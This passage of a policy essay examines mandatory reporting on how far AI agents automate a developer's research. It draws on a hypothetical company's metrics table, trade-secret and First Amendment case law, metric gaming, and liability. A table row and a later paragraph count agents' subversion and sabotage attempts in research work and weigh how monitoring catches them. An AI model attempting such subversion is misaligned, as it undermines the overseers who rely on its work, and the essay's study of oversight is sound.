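| Human review: share of AI-written changes to training code that a person read in full before merging | 71% of 60,000 changes | 94% of 10,000 changes | ±3 points, from a sample of 800 changes | Accounting firm | Public |
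| Unaided long tasks: share of agent tasks longer than eight hours that succeeded without help from staff or contractors | 41% | Not measured | ±4 points, from a sample of 600 tasks | Outside evaluator | Public |
| Internal use: share of all chip-hours spent running models for staff | 22% | 8% | ±2 points, because teams share chips | Accounting firm | Regulator |
| Capital share: computing costs as a share of research and development spending | 78% | 71% | ±1 point, from dividing shared costs | Accounting firm | Regulator |
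| Pace: yearly gain on a capability index, April 2026 to March 2027, compared with the average for 2024 and 2025 | 1.6 times | 1 | 1.2 to 2.3, depending on the scale and the models included | Outside evaluator, with one redaction | Public, with scores for the regulator |
| Subversion attempts: confirmed cases in real research work | 3 | 1 | Probably an undercount | None | Regulator |

Northmere would add that it had not changed any of its methods since its last report. Its own policy sets a threshold at double the baseline pace, so it would also state that its central estimate is below that threshold but the range includes it.

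A single row can mislead when read without the others. A press release could truthfully say that AI designs a third of Northmere's experiments, nearly four times the share a year earlier. But the row on pace shows that progress may have sped up by only a fifth, or may have more than doubled, and it doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI. The growth in internal use makes it more likely that agents, and not just bigger training runs, explain the rise in the capital share.

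The report gives totals as well as percentages because percentages alone would hide its biggest change. The share of code changes that a person read fell from 94 to 71 percent, while the number that nobody read in full rose from 600 to 17,400, or 29 times as many, because agents wrote far more code. If a regulator had adopted ARI's four-day rule, it could have told Northmere to file early once the unread changes passed a set number.

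The row on subversion attempts is the least reliable, since nobody outside the company checked it. The rise from one case to three could mean that the models are behaving worse, monitoring has improved, or agents did several times as much work. To find out, the regulator would have to ask how Northmere caught each one and how much of its agents' work it monitored each year.

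## Trade secrets, compelled speech and gaming

A developer required to file a report like Northmere's could object that the report would help competitors, that the government cannot legally force it to speak, that companies would game the figures, or that the threat of liability would make companies publish less than they do now. All of these objections have some merit, but they are much stronger against some parts of the report than others.

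### What a competitor could learn

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is fighting a California law that makes developers publish summaries of the data they use to train their models. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed with the Supreme Court in a case about drug prices, argues that such disclosure "would hand the keys to xAI's success to its rivals" and weaken the incentive to invent new training methods. The same could happen with research automation. If a developer had to explain how it gets agents to choose good experiments, competitors could copy the method without paying for the failures that led to it. The whole industry might then automate faster, which is the opposite of what many supporters of reporting want.

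Disclosing the level of automation reveals much less than disclosing the method. Competitors can't learn how to automate experiment design from Northmere's statement that AI designed 34 percent of its experiments, measured in chip-hours. But they can learn that the approach works well enough to use at scale, which helps them decide whether to invest in it. How a developer divides its chips between uses is more sensitive, since a sudden shift towards training could reveal that a new model is coming. If every developer has to report, each also learns about the others, though the leader reveals more useful information than it receives.

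A developer that has already announced how much of its code AI writes would struggle to argue that next year's figure is a trade secret. Judges also expect trade secret claims to be specific. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the training-data law for xAI. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its own data to be uniquely sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). He also complained about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

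Publishing a figure six months late would make it less useful to competitors, but also less useful as a warning. A regulator could avoid this problem by receiving the figure immediately and publishing it later. A delay has another drawback for a listed company, because executives who know a material figure before the public does can't legally trade on it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could combine companies' confidential reports into industry-wide figures. With so few leading developers, an average may reveal individual companies' figures. Suppose three companies have automation levels of 30, 45 and 60 percent, and a regulator publishes the average, 45. The company at 30 percent can work out that the other two average 52.5. If one of them has already disclosed that it is at 45, the other must be at 60. American antitrust agencies dealt with a similar problem when health care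 providers shared price and wage data. From 1996 to 2023, the agencies generally treated a survey as safe if at least five providers contributed, none supplied more than a quarter of any figure, and the data were more than three months old. An AI industry figure weighted by computing power could easily fail that test, because a few companies own most of the chips.

Confidential filing protects companies better, but they may overuse it. Oregon makes drug manufacturers explain large price increases to a state agency, which publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a Ninth Circuit decision on the law (Koh and Bea, 2025). The industry's trade association put the total at more than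 10,500 by December 2023. The agency had never published anything that a manufacturer claimed as a trade secret. Oregon's experience suggests that a government can keep companies' secrets, but that companies will claim many when claims are easy to make. A law on AI research could list the figures that are always public and require a written reason for withholding anything else.

Listing those figures in advance would also reduce the risk that the government owes companies compensation for publishing them. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. A company that files a figure knowing the government will publish it has a much weaker claim.

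Leaks are harder to prevent. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, stole unpublished earnings announcements and passed them to traders, who made more than $4 million. A government database on every leading AI developer would attract foreign intelligence services as well as traders. A regulator could limit the damage by collecting only totals and inspecting the detailed logs at the company's offices.

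Secrecy also harms the public. IFP points out that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest a faster trend since Claude Mythos, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Outsiders can't resolve that disagreement without data that only Anthropic has. A legal fellow at the Knight First Amendment Institute argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building these systems shouldn't be "the ones deciding what the public gets to know". Anthropic made such a decision when it redacted material from METR's assessment.

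### When the government can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects the right of both people and companies not to speak. Courts use three tests for laws that compel speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech connected to a business transaction. Under this test, the government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.

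The easiest test for a disclosure rule to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts that customers need. Under *Zauderer*, a required disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to the government's interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

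In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the "uncontroversial" requirement harder to satisfy. California had required licensed clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Ninth Circuit has since blocked warnings that the weedkiller glyphosate may cause cancer, on the ground that scientists disagree about the risk. A developer could make the same argument about a government measure of acceleration, since METR's estimates varied widely with its assumptions.

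*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015) is closer to corporate reporting. To reduce the money that armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo made from minerals, Congress had the SEC require listed companies to investigate where their minerals came from. Companies that couldn't rule out a link to those groups had to say, in SEC reports and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" The D.C. Circuit struck down the required statement but left the rest of the rule in place. The court limited *Zauderer* to advertising and labels, and doubted that the statement was factual and uncontroversial because it made companies accept moral responsibility for a war. A required statement that "our research is unsafely automated" would have the same defect, unlike a count of chip-hours.

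In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports would make companies take positions on disputed political questions in the state's terms. But it suggested that California could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. By that reasoning, a state could probably make a developer publish its own automation threshold, but would have a weaker case for making it say whether its research was "dangerously" automated.

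xAI wants courts to go further. Its brief argues that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertisements, and that strict scrutiny should normally apply when a law makes a silent company speak. Otherwise, it warns, states could demand to know how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works. That example is awkwardly close to a report on how a developer does its research. The best reply is that governments already collect huge amounts of information of this kind, including executives' pay, chemical use and injuries from medical devices. The Ninth Circuit made this point in the Oregon case and saw "several compelling reasons" to treat reports to a government agency more leniently than statements a company must make directly to the public, unless the reports contain political or ideological opinions. It didn't have to adopt that approach, because it upheld the Oregon law under intermediate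 scrutiny anyway.

Judge Carlos Bea partly dissented in the Oregon case. He would have struck down the requirement that manufacturers explain their price increases, but he accepted that the state could make them report facts about a drug, namely its price, sales revenue and time on the market.

### The latest rulings

In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the state may require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy but not, for now, "indirect" emissions, such as those of their suppliers, or the financial risks they face from climate change. The ruling is preliminary, so it concerns which side is likely to win.

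WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated reports of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because the figures were factual and mattered to investors. The majority wrote that they "function like product warnings in capital markets". The court also rejected the argument that California should have limited the duty to public companies, which would help a state that wanted reports from unlisted AI developers. It thought suppliers' emissions were too weakly linked to investors' decisions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that the risk-reporting requirement failed because it made companies predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and make value judgments about how a company should respond to climate change.

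The state also argued that the emissions figures would prevent misleading statements, but the court found no evidence that companies routinely misled people when discussing climate change. A legislature that justified automation reports as a way to prevent exaggerated AI claims could face the same problem. It would do better to rely on investors' need for information, and also on safety if it had evidence that reporting improves it.

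California's training data law is still in court. Judge Bernal treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare AI models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he let California enforce the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI presented its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on November 18 and that the court had published no decision ten days later. The Supreme Court could change the rules for all of these laws. In June it asked the federal government whether it should hear the challenge to Oregon's drug pricing law, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* lists the petition's questions, which include whether intermediate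 scrutiny is the right test for a duty to report to the government.

The table applies these rulings to possible parts of an automation report. Its entries are forecasts of how courts would rule, and a decision in either pending case could change them.

| Part of the report | Closest ruling | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours used by agents, or computing's share of research spending | A company's own emissions | Safest |
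| Share of AI-written code changes that a person read | A company's own emissions | Fairly safe |
| The company's own threshold and whether it has declared it met | Existing policies in *X Corp.* | Fairly safe |
| Pace of progress on an index chosen by the government | Glyphosate warnings | Uncertain |
| How far suppliers or customers have automated their work | Suppliers' emissions | Exposed |
| Predictions of catastrophic harm | Climate risk reports | Most exposed |

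The items in the first two rows may still be too weakly connected to a transaction. Oregon's reports were about drugs on sale, while few customers choose a chatbot based on who designed the experiments behind it. A state could argue more convincingly that investors need the figures, since developers themselves tell investors that automation will determine which companies succeed.

### When a number becomes a target

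The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Companies can change a reported number without changing what it was supposed to measure, and the share of code written by AI is easy to manipulate in this way.

A developer can change the share of its code credited to AI agents without changing the research that people and agents do. Suppose agents write 7,000 of the 10,000 lines it merges in a week, or 70 percent. To impress investors, the developer could have an agent reformat its engineers' files every night, so that its software credits the agent with 2,000 lines that people wrote. The share would rise to 90 percent. To avoid a regulator's attention, it could instead tell engineers to paste the agents' code into their own editors and submit it under their own names. If they did this with 4,000 lines, the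 share would fall to 30 percent.

A better definition would stop both tricks by counting a line as AI-written if a model composed it, whoever submitted it. But the developer could still ask its agents to write verbose code. If the agents write 27,000 lines to do the job of 7,000, and people still write 3,000, the AI-written share rises from 70 to 90 percent even though every line is correctly labeled.

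Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that several can make up for one another's weaknesses. If the share of AI-written code fell from 70 to 30 percent while staff used as many chips as before to run models, a regulator would have good reason to ask why. The comparison works best when the figures come from different records, because faulty attribution software would distort every figure drawn from it.

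Outside checks are better at catching false labels than at catching poor measures. An accounting firm that sampled the long-winded code would confirm that AI wrote 90 percent of it, but someone with technical knowledge would have to point out that the code was three or four times longer than necessary. Regulators also need to measure things in ways that companies haven't prepared for. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software recognized the test. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road, where one car produced at least 15 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI regulator could similarly choose a few weeks of work at random and ask for a figure the company doesn't normally report.

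Thresholds need particular care because they can tempt organizations to adjust their figures. When English ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. A duty that begins at a doubling of research speed would similarly tempt AI developers to adjust their figures to stay below the threshold. Regulators could reduce that temptation by phasing in duties and using the figures mainly to decide where to investigate.

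### Whether liability silences companies

Most of what outsiders know about research automation comes from statements that no law required. If every such statement could lead to a lawsuit, companies might publish less and stop giving evaluators like METR voluntary access.

Research on earnings forecasts partly supports this worry. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson found in 2001 that high-technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress created the safe harbor in 1995. Rogers and Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them. But Houston, Lin and colleagues found in 2019 that companies issued fewer forecasts, on average, when legal changes made lawsuits less likely. One explanation is that the risk of a lawsuit encourages companies to reveal bad news early, before shareholders can accuse them of hiding it.

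These studies apply only partly to AI research. Investors can eventually compare an earnings forecast with the actual result, but they can't do that with an estimate of how much AI has accelerated research. Shareholders also rarely lose money when a company understates an acceleration, so the threat of shareholder lawsuits could make a company more careful about claiming one while giving it little reason to admit one.

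Congress has protected uncertain technical statements before. In 1998 it worried that companies would not say whether their computers could handle the year 2000 because they feared being sued if they were wrong. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act protected such statements in most civil suits unless the speaker knew they were false, meant to deceive or was reckless about their accuracy. It did not protect statements in companies' SEC filings from securities suits. Companies had other reasons to discuss the problem, so it is hard to say how much the act increased disclosure.

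A similar protection could cover reported estimates of uplift and acceleration if the company describes its method, gives a range, keeps its records and corrects errors promptly. Suppose a developer reports a speedup of 1.6 times, with a range of 1.2 to 2.3, and a better analysis later finds 2.1. The developer should be protected unless its board had already received the 2.1 estimate when it reported 1.6. Simple counts need less protection because a company can check them before publishing.

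Such a rule would also give companies a reason to report voluntarily. The Ninth Circuit named incentives for voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to requiring California's climate risk reports, so a legislature might try incentives first for the most exposed parts of an automation report. The chilling argument is much weaker for the required parts, because a company can't reduce its legal risk by staying silent. It could still omit everything optional and make its required answers as bland as possible.

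### Shareholders and everyone else

Investor disclosure has a more basic limitation as a safety measure, which is that it focuses on losses to shareholders, and these can be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that ruins it and does $2 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $200 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the company's value. A court could easily find that immaterial. Everyone else has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. Many shareholders would bear some of that through their other investments, but securities law is mainly concerned with their decisions about this company's shares.

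Investors might even reward the developers that worry regulators most. If two companies publish the share of experiments that AI designs, the one that keeps more people involved may look slower and find it harder to raise money. IFP says that policy should "avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies". If companies also published how much AI-written work people review, it would help investors see why one company is moving more slowly, though they might still prefer the faster one.

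Under the First Amendment cases, a disclosure requirement that helps investors is easier to defend than one that serves only public safety. A legislature can still pursue both aims. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit accepted reducing emissions as a substantial government interest and credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting. No comparable evidence yet shows that reporting on research automation makes AI safer.

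A safety regulator most wants to know how likely a company thinks a catastrophe is, but a requirement to publish that judgment is also the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The regulator could instead collect facts about unreviewed code, agents' access to critical systems and attempts at sabotage, and have its own experts estimate the risk. The Ninth Circuit suggested something similar for suppliers' emissions when it said that California could produce its own estimates.
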